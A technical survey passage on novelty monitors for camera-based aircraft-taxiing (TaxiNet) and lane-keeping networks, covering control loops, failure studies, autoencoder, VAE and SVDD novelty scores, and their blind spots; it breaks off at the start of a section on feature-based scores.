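# Novelty monitors for camera-based aircraft taxiing and lane-keeping networks

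## The taxiing and lane-keeping networks and where a monitor sits

A novelty monitor is a program that runs beside a neural network and scores how much each input differs from the network's training data. When the score passes a set level, the monitor raises an alarm and a simpler mechanism takes over. Monitors are well suited to vehicles that steer by camera, such as an aircraft taxiing down a runway or a car keeping to its lane. In these vehicles, a network turns each image into one or two numbers that set the steering, so an error in its output causes a steering error almost at once.

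### TaxiNet

Much of the work on taxiing uses a network called TaxiNet. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an experimental system that Boeing developed for the Assured Autonomy program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. A camera on the right wing faces forward along the runway. From each image, the network estimates the *cross-track error*, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centerline in metres, and the *heading error*, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline in degrees.

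Despite their names, both quantities describe the aircraft's position or heading relative to the line, not mistakes by the network. An aircraft 3 m to the side of the line has a cross-track error of 3 m however accurate the network is. The *perception error* is the difference between the true position or heading and the network's estimate. A network like this one, which outputs continuous numbers rather than a class, is a *regression network*.

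A DARPA program sought evidence that machines with learned components are safe. DARPA (2017) wrote that simulation gives very little confidence about rare events with grave consequences. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the program's goal was "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case at design time, then keep monitoring and updating it while the system runs. A novelty monitor is part of that later monitoring. The program used taxiing as its test problem for aircraft on the ground, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports the results of the first 18 months. Teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a rig running X-Plane, a flight simulator with realistic graphics, and on a small test aircraft. During the live exercise, their software detected when someone had added noise to the camera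 feed or obscured it, and stopped the aircraft until taxiing could safely resume. DARPA gives neither the number of trials nor the detection rate, so the exercise shows that the arrangement can work on a real aircraft, but not how often it does. Collins Aerospace also ran its own monitored demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform.

### From estimate to steering

The version of the loop that later papers tend to copy comes from Stanford. In it, a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the controller as

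φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

where p is the cross-track error in metres, θ the heading error in degrees, and φ the steering angle in degrees. This is a proportional controller: the further off the aircraft is, the harder it steers back. In each time step Δt the aircraft then moves by

p ← p + v Δt sin θ  and  θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

with speed v = 5 m/s and wheelbase L = 5 m. Since v/L is 1 per second, one degree of steering turns the aircraft by about one degree per second.

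Suppose the aircraft is 2 m to the side of the centerline and pointing straight ahead, so p = 2 and θ = 0. With a correct estimate, the command is −1.48 degrees, a gentle turn back to the centerline. If the network outputs 1 m, the command halves to −0.74 degrees. If it outputs −1 m, the command becomes +0.74 degrees and the aircraft steers away from the centerline. The controller receives only the two estimates, so it cannot detect either error.

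What happens next depends on how the error behaves over time. If the estimate is always 1 m too low, the aircraft settles where the estimate is zero, which is 1 m from the line, and stays there. A steady mistake of one degree in heading parks it about 0.6 m out. An output that freezes is worse. If the network goes on outputting −1 m wherever the aircraft is, while its heading estimate stays correct, the aircraft turns until 0.44 θ cancels the 0.74, at about 1.7 degrees. It then drifts sideways at 0.15 m/s. Starting 2 m out, it would be 10 m out in roughly a minute. (These figures follow from the two equations above; they aren't measurements.)

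### How the network fails

Fremont and colleagues give the most useful account of what goes wrong in practice. They tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit that searches simulated conditions for ones that break a requirement. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. It supplied the network without describing the training images, so the testers did not know in advance where the gaps in those images might be.

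The testers varied six things in X-Plane: two coordinates of starting position, the starting direction, the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Some runs began as much as 8 m off the line and 30 degrees askew, which violated the original requirement from the start, so the testers relaxed it. The new requirement gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and required it to stay there.

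The aircraft met the relaxed requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The testers then repeated the failed cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. All of them passed, so every failure came from perception error rather than the controller.

Two of the causes were easy to guess. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. The third was harder to find, because performance swung up and down on cloudless afternoons even though the images were bright and sharp and the network did very well at noon. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. When the testers switched off shadows in X-Plane, the swings disappeared.

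That result matters for anyone building a monitor, because how odd an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how wrong the network will be. A sunny afternoon does not look strange to a person, and a tire mark that the testers painted on the runway had a negligible effect, so they dropped it from the experiments. Whether a computed score is a better guide has to be measured.

Retraining helped a good deal. With a training set of the same size, but drawn from the full range of positions and weather, 82% of runs met the requirement and 3.9% left the runway. In a variant with more evenly spread training conditions, 83% met the requirement and 0.6% left the runway. Performance no longer depended on time of day or cloud. The runway crossing remained a problem. With a version trained on extra images from around the crossing, 86% of runs met the requirement and 0.5% left the runway, but the aircraft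 still strayed several metres at the crossing and tracked less well elsewhere. Training an already retrained network further with added images of the crossing lowered its pass rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that Boeing never meant the prototype for deployment.

Perception error depends on the aircraft's position and heading as well as the weather. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) used X-Plane to compute the set of starting positions from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway, first with a network's estimates and then with perfect ones. The network enlarged that set most near the runway's edges. When the aircraft is close to the edge and pointing away from the centerline, the image shows little of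 the runway and the estimates are badly wrong. One bad estimate can therefore steer the aircraft to a place where the next image is harder to interpret. Only a *closed-loop test*, in which the network's outputs steer the vehicle and so determine the next images, reveals this effect.

### Several networks under one name

"TaxiNet" refers to more than one network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes Boeing's model as having 24 layers, five of them convolutional (layers that scan the image for local patterns). The VerifAI figures come from a copy that the Berkeley team trained itself after learning Boeing's training settings; the results on Boeing's copy were qualitatively the same. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes another wing-camera network, from an industrial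 partner, with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) at Stanford, by contrast, wanted a network small enough for verification software to handle quickly. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the image to greyscale, divided it into 128 boxes, averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each box, and shifted the values so that their mean was 0.5. This reduced the original colour image from 216,000 numbers to 128, forming an image of 8 × 16 pixels. The network that processes it has 32 hidden units.

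| Work | Network input | Steering | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | wing-camera image from X-Plane | Boeing's handwritten controller | more than 1.5 m from the centerline |
| Julian and colleagues | 8 × 16 greyscale | rudder = 0.015 p + 0.008 θ | more than 10 m |
| Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16 greyscale | φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ | leaving the runway |
| Chakraborty and Bansal | 360 × 200 colour | turn rate = tan(−0.74 p − 0.44 θ) | 10 m or more |
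| Păsăreanu and colleagues | taxiway image | straight, left or right only | more than 8 m, or more than 35 degrees |

Shifting every image to a mean of 0.5 helps the small network cope with changes in lighting, but it also removes information about overall brightness. A novelty score computed on the shrunken image therefore could not reflect the drop in brightness at dusk, although one computed on the full image could.

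In 400 ordinary runs, the small Stanford network kept the aircraft close to the centerline, at an average distance of 0.287 m after 20 seconds. Julian and colleagues then searched for small disturbances to the image and found that changing each pixel by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to take the aircraft more than 10 m off the line in 26 steps. Neither result is comparable with the 55% from VerifAI, because the network, the starting conditions and the definition of failure are all different.

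Researchers still use the benchmark. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) kept Katz's control law and added random noise to the small images. An aircraft starting 5 m from the centerline did not have a 90% probability of getting within 1 m of it over the next 100 m. Reaching that probability required a band of 1.9 m or 2.25 m, depending on the statistical method. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also uses the downsampled images, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses taxiing as one of its two case studies.

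### Lane keeping

The car version usually skips the middle step and outputs the steering angle directly from the image. Engineers record the forward camera images and steering wheel angles while a person drives, then train the network to predict the angle from the image. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network of 2016 is the well-known early example. Most monitoring experiments on such networks run in a simulator, commonly the one Udacity released for its online self-driving course or CARLA, an open-source simulator of town traffic.

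The lane-keeping assistants already on the road are closer to TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that they also use a network for perception and leave the steering to conventional software. The difference between this design and a network that steers directly is smaller than it looks. The last layer of the small Stanford network and its control law are both linear, so Julian and colleagues merged them to get a network that maps an image directly to a rudder command.

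The two kinds of network differ in how their errors can be measured, which affects monitoring. X-Plane holds the aircraft's true position, so a researcher can compute the perception error for every image. A steering-angle network doesn't estimate position, so the closest equivalent is the difference between its angle and the human driver's. But competent drivers vary in how they steer the same bend, so a large difference may be harmless. A small difference can still put the car over the line if it persists.

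### Why the output gives no warning

Training a regression network usually means minimising the squared difference between its output and the recorded answer, averaged over the training images. For a given kind of image, this error is smallest when the network outputs the average of the recorded answers. The output does not show how widely those answers vary.

If something hides the markings in a set of training images, and the half taken 4 m to the left of the centerline look the same as the half taken 4 m to the right, the output that minimizes squared error is 0 m. The network also outputs 0 m for a clear image of an aircraft exactly on the centerline, so the controller responds to both in the same way.

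Training does not constrain the network's output for images unlike any in the training set, but the network still produces its two estimates, even for a blank frame. The estimates may also look plausible. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that Boeing's network normalises its outputs to the safe range, so it cannot produce an estimate such as 40 m, which would reveal the problem.

A classifier gives slightly more indication of uncertainty than a plain regression network because it outputs a score for each class, and similar scores across classes can indicate doubt. However, it can still give a high score to the wrong class on unfamiliar images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) treats taxiing as classification, with five ranges of cross-track error and three of heading error. Engineers can also train a regression network to output a variance along with its estimate,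 but the network learns both from the same training images, so the variance is no more reliable than the estimate on new kinds of images.

### The monitored loop

The warning therefore has to come from somewhere else. A novelty monitor takes it from the image, or from what the network computes on the way to its answer:

```
camera image ---> regression network ---> estimates ---> controller ---> steering
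      |                   |                                  ^
      |                   | (features, weights)              |
      v                   v                                  |
      +-----> novelty score ---> above threshold? --- no ----+


|


yes


|


v
                                     fallback
```

The *novelty score* is a number that rises as an image looks less like the training images. The two main kinds are *reconstruction errors* and *feature-based scores*. A reconstruction error is the difference between the image and a copy rebuilt by an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and restore images. A feature-based score is computed from the regression network's activations or weight gradients. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds the *alarm threshold*. The system then switches to a *fallback* that doesn't rely on the network, such as braking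 to a stop.

There are other places to put a monitor. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists monitors that check the network's outputs against bounds or against one another, and monitors that check the state of the aircraft, such as its position on the runway. It also raises the question of whether engineers can make the monitor simpler to verify than the network it guards, which may well not be possible if the monitor is itself a neural network.

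Păsăreanu and colleagues built a monitor that checks the network's outputs. They used a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft to work out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe whatever its true position, and treated any other sequence as a violation. The guarantee holds within that model, but for both networks they tried, the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer. A novelty monitor gives no such guarantee because it takes no account of steering, but it can raise an alarm before an unusual image has led to a dangerous command.

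*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) defines a *perception fault*, which is needed to judge whether an alarm was right. The perception error e has one entry for each estimated quantity. The estimate is reliable as long as ‖A e‖∞ ≤ α, where the matrix A scales the entries and α sets the tolerance, and a fault occurs when the inequality fails. For taxiing, this can be as simple as a limit in metres on the position error and a limit in degrees on the heading error. The designer chooses these limits. Looser limits require the controller to leave more room for errors that count as normal, while tighter limits trigger the fallback more often.

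In the same paper, the system has three things at every step: the network's estimate, a score, and a second measurement that stays trustworthy when the camera network fails. While the score stays low, the controller steers by the estimate and keeps ready a fallback plan that uses only the second measurement. After an alarm, the vehicle carries out the plan made one step earlier until it reaches a state where it can safely remain. The safety proof holds only if the alarm comes no later than the first fault, which can be a demanding condition. Julian and colleagues used one image per second, and an aircraft at 5 m/s with a heading error of 20 degrees moves 1.7 m sideways between images, more than Boeing's 1.5 m.

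No part of this loop measures the perception error while the vehicle is moving, so the monitor relies on a link between novelty and error. An image is *out-of-distribution* if it comes from conditions that the training data did not represent. The network may still handle such an image well, and it may fail on an image from familiar conditions. Two rates measure how often the monitor is wrong. The *miss rate* is the share of real faults that raise no alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of fault-free cases that raise one. At one image per second, a false alarm rate of 1% per image would stop the aircraft about every 100 seconds, or every 500 m of taxiing, if alarms occurred at random.

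## Scoring an image by how badly an autoencoder rebuilds it

One of the earliest novelty scores for a steering network predates DAVE-2 by 24 years. At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system used small networks to steer a test vehicle from camera images. Each network learned to copy a person's steering from about three minutes of driving over a quarter to half a mile of road. It could handle only the kind of road it had learned, so Pomerleau wanted a score for how far to trust the steering on each image. His *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) describes the method, known as IRRE.

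### Rebuilding the image from the steering network's own units

The ALVINN network took in an image of 30 × 32 pixels, or 960 numbers, and passed it through a much smaller layer of hidden units to 30 output units that encoded the steering direction. The hidden layer is too small to keep all the information in an image. In training, its units come to encode features that recur in the images, such as the position and angle of the road edges and lane markers.

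IRRE attaches another 960 output units to the same hidden layer, one for each pixel. The network trains to match the driver's steering and reproduce the input image at the same time. The hidden units carry enough information to rebuild the image on a road like the training road, but not at a fork or on a road with an extra lane, where the rebuilt image looks much less like the input.

Pomerleau measured the resemblance with the correlation between the input image I and the rebuilt image R:

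ρ(I, R) = (mean(I·R) − mean(I) · mean(R)) / (σ_I σ_R)

Here mean(I·R) is the average product of pixels at the same position in the two images, and σ is the standard deviation of an image's pixel values. The score is 1 − ρ, which is 0 when the two images have the same pattern, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when one is the negative of the other. Pomerleau preferred correlation to a plain distance between pixel values because correlation ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast, which vary even on familiar roads.

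On a test road, the score rose and fell closely with the steering error. The vehicle drove faster when the score was low. When a rough map showed an intersection ahead, the vehicle treated a sharp rise in the score as a sign that it had arrived. It also ran networks for different roads in parallel and steered by the one with the lowest score. In this way it drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

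This score should follow the steering error because the rebuilt image and the steering command come from the same hidden units. If those units fail to encode where the road goes, both outputs suffer. But the units now have to encode everything in the image, including details irrelevant to steering, which could make the steering worse. Pomerleau saw no such harm in tests. If it did appear, a separate group of hidden units could do the rebuilding, but Pomerleau left open whether the score would then still predict the network's errors.

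### A separate autoencoder

Most later monitors complete that separation by using a second network that shares only its training images with the first. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used one on a robot that steered by camera. When the image was novel, the robot went back to a cautious behaviour that did not depend on learning. In familiar kinds of places, it could use its network and travel 50% faster than with the cautious behaviour alone. The Stanford taxiing tests and SelfOracle, a 2020 lane-keeping monitor, also use separate autoencoders.

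A separate autoencoder works in four steps.

1. The *encoder* turns the image x into a short list of numbers, the *code*.
2. The layer that holds the code is the *bottleneck*. It has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the encoder has to discard most of the detail.
3. The *decoder* turns the code back into a full image x̂.
4. Training adjusts both halves to make x̂ as close to x as possible, using only images from normal conditions.

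The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error over the n pixels:

e(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

For a colour image, the sum runs over width, height and the three colour channels. The hope is that the autoencoder uses the few numbers in its code to represent what normal images have in common, and so rebuilds other images badly.

Suppose every training image is a row of four pixels with a bright line across the middle two, in stronger or weaker light, so that the values are always in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 1. One code number is then enough to rebuild any of these images. The encoder computes z = (x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄)/10, and the decoder outputs (z, 2z, 2z, z). The image (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4) has z = 0.4 and is rebuilt exactly, so its error is 0. An image with a dark strip between two bright edges, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8), has z = 0.32, so the decoder outputs (0.32, 0.64, 0.64, 0.32), which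 is a bright line again. The pixel differences are 0.48, −0.24, −0.24 and 0.48, and the error, the mean of their squares, is 0.144.

Engineers can add this monitor without changing the driving network, which is why Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) chose the design in *DeepGuard*. But the score no longer depends on what the driving network encodes. The autoencoder may badly rebuild a part of the image that the driving network ignores, or accurately rebuild an image on which the driving network makes an error. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, stayed closer to Pomerleau's arrangement. Their driving network is itself an autoencoder, and the monitor uses that network's own latent code to detect situations for which it had too little training.

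### Resolution, bottleneck and type of autoencoder

The mean squared error is an average over all pixels, so a small object has little effect on it. If an object covers 1% of the pixels and each of those is off by 0.5, the error rises by only 0.0025. The alarm level in DeepGuard was 0.05, twenty times that increase. Fog or rain changes most of the image, so it is much more likely to raise the score.

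Fine texture such as gravel or grass is practically random, so no short code can capture it. At high resolution, every image therefore has some reconstruction error unrelated to novelty. Shrinking the image averages out this texture and makes the autoencoder faster, but it also averages out thin or distant objects.

The size of the bottleneck affects how well an autoencoder detects novel images. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, repeated a test by Richter and Roy with an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. An image counted as novel if its error exceeded that of 99% of the training images. The autoencoder flagged all 100 letters it was shown. Rausch and colleagues then retrained it without the digits 2, 3 and 5, and it missed 83 of 100 images of those digits. Its hidden layers had 50 units each, which was evidently enough to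 rebuild digits it had never seen.

Rausch and colleagues next sized the bottleneck to suit the task. For a classifier with n classes, they allow between log₂ n (rounded up) and n units, which gives three to seven for the remaining seven digits. With seven units in the middle and larger layers around them, the autoencoder missed only 8% of the unknown digits. It also raised false alarms on 8% of the known ones, although a 99% threshold should give about 1%. The rule has no obvious equivalent for a regression network, which has two outputs and no classes, but the general finding should carry over. The autoencoder catches letters easily because they are built differently from digits, and it misses images that have familiar parts in a new arrangement.

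A bottleneck can also be too narrow. The autoencoder then rebuilds even ordinary images badly, so their errors rise towards those of novel images.

Convolutional layers are the normal choice for camera images. They apply the same small filters everywhere, so a lane marking learned in one part of the image is easy to rebuild in another. That generality has a price, since edges and patches of colour are common to familiar and unfamiliar scenes. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) differs in its code. For each code variable the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of one number, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

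E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL

The first term rewards faithful rebuilding, and KL measures how far the code's distributions are from the standard normal distribution. A plain VAE has β = 1. A β-VAE uses a larger β, which penalizes information in the code more heavily and tends to leave a few variables informative while the rest carry almost no information. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE can produce several slightly different rebuilt copies of one image, and its code has a known reference distribution, so the code alone can supply a score.

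### Scoring the code instead of the pixels

For one code variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the standard normal distribution is

D = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A latent variable with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 contributes about 2.3. If an unusual image pushes μ to 4, the contribution rises to about 9.8. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) averaged D over selected variables to get a novelty score for a DAVE-2 network driving in CARLA. This score doesn't use the decoder, so the monitor needs only the encoder at run time.

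The β-VAE had 30 code variables, with β = 1.4. The monitor used only the five whose divergence varied most across scenes with varying rain and scenes with varying brightness. One of the five responded mostly to rain and another mostly to brightness, so those two could also suggest the cause of a high score. In a test scene where the rain setting jumped from 40 to 60, beyond the training limit of 50, the overall score and the rain variable rose but the brightness variable did not. When brightness jumped instead, the brightness variable rose and the rain variable did not. On a road with unfamiliar buildings and traffic lights, in familiar weather, the overall score rose at once and neither of the two variables changed much.

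The divergence can score an unfamiliar image as more normal than a training image. An informative variable usually has a small σ, so ordinary images already score well above zero. If an unfamiliar image leaves the encoder with nothing to encode, and it outputs μ near 0 and σ near 1, the divergence falls to nearly 0. Whether this happens on, say, a washed-out frame depends on the encoder, and a designer can check by running such frames through it.

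Another way to score the code is to drop the decoder altogether. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared a VAE's reconstruction error with *deep support vector data description* (SVDD). SVDD trains a network φ to send all normal images close to a fixed point c, and the score is the squared distance

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

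An autoencoder is trained to copy images and detects novelty only as a by-product, whereas SVDD's training objective is closer to novelty detection itself. A network that mapped every image to c, normal or not, would meet that objective perfectly, so the SVDD network leaves out bias terms and bounded activation functions to prevent this. Cai and Koutsoukos still trained an autoencoder first, to give the SVDD network its starting weights.

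### One frame or several

A single frame can score high for a trivial reason, so both groups pool evidence over time, with the same statistical tools. They set aside some normal images for calibration, 2,040 in the case of Cai and Koutsoukos and 2,000 in the case of Ramakrishna and colleagues. The *p-value* of a new image is the fraction of calibration images that score at least as high. Normal images have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while novel ones have p-values close to 0. A run of N p-values then combines into one number, a *martingale*:

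M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

The integral avoids having to choose a value for ε. What matters is how violently M reacts to many small p-values. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, and ten of 0.01 give about 180 million, which is why both groups work with the logarithm. (If an image outscores the whole calibration set, its p-value is 0 and M is infinite, so the code needs a floor.)

Finally, a running total called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, raises the alarm when M stays high:

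S ← max(0, S + ln M − δ), with an alarm when S > τ

In one setting, Cai and Koutsoukos used N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. With p-values of 0.01, ln M is about 19, so S grows by about 13 per frame and reaches the alarm level τ in 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds at their 20 frames per second.

The VAE score gets its N values from N rebuilt copies of the current frame, and CUSUM then accumulates the evidence across frames. SVDD cannot generate copies, so it gets its N values from the last N frames, and detection depends on M alone. The VAE's copies all come from the same frame, and successive video frames resemble each other, so neither method produces the independent p-values that the theory requires. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the similarity between frames and keep the window short.

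They tested both in CARLA on emergency braking. The monitored network estimates the distance to a stopped car ahead, so it is a regression network, like TaxiNet. Its training images had a rain setting of at most 20 out of 100. The rain rose past 20 in 92 of 200 simulated approaches. In one of those, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

| Detector | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Misses in 92 runs with heavier rain | Average delay | Run time per frame |
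|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 to 20 copies | 0 to 2 | 0 | 17.6 to 19.8 frames | 19 to 75 ms |
| SVDD, 5 to 20 frames | 0 to 2 | 0 | 12.0 to 20.9 frames | about 2.2 ms |

These results are very good, with two qualifications. A run counted as novel when the rain setting passed 20, whether or not the distance estimate was wrong, so the zero is the share of rainy runs missed, not the share of faults missed. Cai and Koutsoukos describe both detectors as fast enough for real time, but a frame arrives every 50 ms in this test, so the VAE with 20 copies cannot keep up. SVDD keeps up easily and was no less accurate.

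The vehicle also keeps moving while the monitor waits for several frames. Ramakrishna and colleagues used a window of 20 frames at 13 frames per second, about 1.5 seconds, during which their simulated car moved less than a metre at 0.5 m/s. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would cover nearly 8 m in that time. At the small Stanford network's rate of one image per second, it would cover 100 m over 20 frames. The alarm can come before the window is full, but a designer should calculate the distance for an aircraft before reusing a 20-frame window from a car simulator.

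Hussain and colleagues used a simpler filter, an autoregressive model that predicts each value as a weighted sum of the previous ones. They trained their autoencoder on 120,624 sunny images from the Udacity simulator and used the filter to smooth the reconstruction errors before comparing them with the threshold.

### Unfamiliar images that score low

Pooling frames doesn't help if the score stays low on all of them. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this can happen with reconstruction error. A linear autoencoder with d code numbers perfectly rebuilds every point on a d-dimensional flat surface that extends without limit beyond the training data. In the four-pixel example, this surface is the line of all multiples of (1, 2, 2, 1).

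Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many act almost like linear ones beyond the edge of their training data. They commonly use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The network becomes nearly linear in that region because no further units switch on or off. Sigmoid units, which level off for large positive and negative inputs, behave better there, but they are hard to train in deep networks and can still rebuild mixtures of two kinds of training image.

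To show this on pictures, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. They picked a code away from those of the training images and decoded it into a shape that resembles none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times higher. (These figures can't be per-pixel averages on a 0-to-1 scale, which cannot exceed 1.) With an autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, while the lowest training error was 1.61. So a narrow bottleneck, which helped Rausch and colleagues a great deal, does not guarantee that novel images will have high reconstruction errors.

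Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately, and a camera on a taxiing aircraft may never produce anything like them. Whether the effect appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting weights and even the training epoch, so an autoencoder that passes its tests may differ from one that fails only in its random seed. They recommend searching for such images before relying on the detector, by decoding a grid of codes if the bottleneck is small and by an optimisation search if it is large.

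Dark images are a more ordinary worry. The four-pixel autoencoder shows why, if it sees the following images:

| Image | Pixels | Mean squared error | Pomerleau's 1 − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with slight noise | 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Dark strip, bright edges | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.144 | 2 |
| The same at a quarter of the light | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.009 | 2 |
| Featureless and dark | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | undefined |
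| Ordinary, with a lamp at the edge | 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.081 | 0.77 |

Cutting the light to a quarter divides the squared error by 16, and the featureless dark frame scores as more normal than an ordinary noisy one. A black frame, which a failed camera might produce, would score exactly 0. Correlation does better on the dim strip, where the score stays at 2. On a uniform image, however, it divides zero by zero, and the program has to treat that as an alarm.

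It is less clear how badly this affects real autoencoders. Bouman and Heskes cite a 2022 proposal by Zhou that some unfamiliar images are easy to rebuild because they produce smaller activations in the network. This fits the toy example, but it is an explanation, not a measurement on dark road images. There is some contrary evidence, as Rausch and colleagues credit Amini and colleagues with detecting night driving as novel after training on daytime images. However, a night road has headlights and reflections, unlike a blank frame. Anyone with a taxiing monitor's autoencoder can easily test the effect by darkening the training images in steps and plotting the score. A simple check on average brightness would catch the black frame in any case.

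Several remedies add a second signal. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) adds a distance to the reconstruction error, measured from the image's code to the codes of the training images and scaled by how much the training codes vary in each direction. This would catch an image that the decoder rebuilds well from an unusual code, but not one whose code lies among the normal ones, and Bouman and Heskes found that such images exist. Another remedy limits what the autoencoder can rebuild by giving it a memory of normal patterns, but according to Bouman and Heskes this also makes it rebuild ordinary images much worse. They look more favourably on methods that train the autoencoder to rebuild badly outside the normal data.

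### Harmless images that score high

The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. A lamp at the edge leaves the line where it was, and a network that estimates position could well ignore it, but the squared error is 16 times that of the ordinary image. Cai and Koutsoukos saw this happen in the braking test. In a run with normal rain, the car passed a speed limit sign that the VAE rebuilt poorly. The p-values dropped and the martingale rose until the sign was behind the car. SVDD reacted less, which they attributed to its window of frames.

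In their other, larger experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 simulated drives with black lines painted on the road to mislead a network that steers from the image. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, about a third, the paint was novel but did not cause a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether the images alone can distinguish the drives that ended in a crash from those that did not. For aircraft, a good test case would be the tire mark that Fremont and colleagues painted on their simulated runway, which had negligible effect on TaxiNet.

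An autoencoder trained without the driving network has no information about which image details affect that network's output. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) addresses this by using information from the trained driving network and replacing the usual pixel comparison with a different measure of image similarity.

### Comparing the network's answers

Rausch and colleagues dropped the pixel comparison. In what they call *semantic novelty detection*, the autoencoder still rebuilds the image, and the monitored network then processes both the original and the copy. The image counts as known if the network gives the same answer for both. With their digit classifier, this caught all 100 unknown digits and all 100 letters, but false alarms on known digits rose from 8% to 20%.

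For a taxiing network, the same check would compare two estimates of cross-track error and raise an alarm when they differ by more than the controller can tolerate. The score would then be in metres, and a badly rebuilt traffic sign would not raise it as long as the estimate did not change. Rausch and colleagues tested only digits and letters. If the false alarm rate were near 20% per image, an aircraft taking one image per second would stop every few seconds.

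The check can also fail when the autoencoder accurately rebuilds an image of a runway with hidden markings. The network then gives the same estimate for the original and the rebuilt image, so the monitor raises no alarm even if that estimate is wrong.

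## Scoring an image from the regression network's own features and weights

A separate autoencoder raises alarms on harmless signs and painted lines, and it is also poor at detecting faults inside the driving network. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, report that SelfOracle is criticised mainly for using no information about that network. It can score a sunny, familiar road as normal while a badly trained network steers the vehicle off it. A score computed from the driving network's own activations, weights and gradients ought to follow the network's errors more closely, because those quantities depend on what the network has learned to use. Pomerleau's score was an early example of this approach.

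In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, who work on detecting runways during landing, distinguish out-of-distribution monitoring from *out-of-model-scope* monitoring. The latter rejects images on which the particular network will fail, even if the images are familiar. The same score can serve either purpose, and the two differ mainly in which alarms a test counts as correct. They also point out that most existing detectors come from image classification, so some need changes before they work on a regression network.

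### Distance from the training activations

The simplest feature-based scores treat the activations of one layer as a point in space and measure how far it lies from the points that training images produce. The designer picks a layer, usually near the output, runs the training images through the network once, and stores the activation vector h(x) of each. The *Mahalanobis* score summarises the stored vectors by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

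s(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

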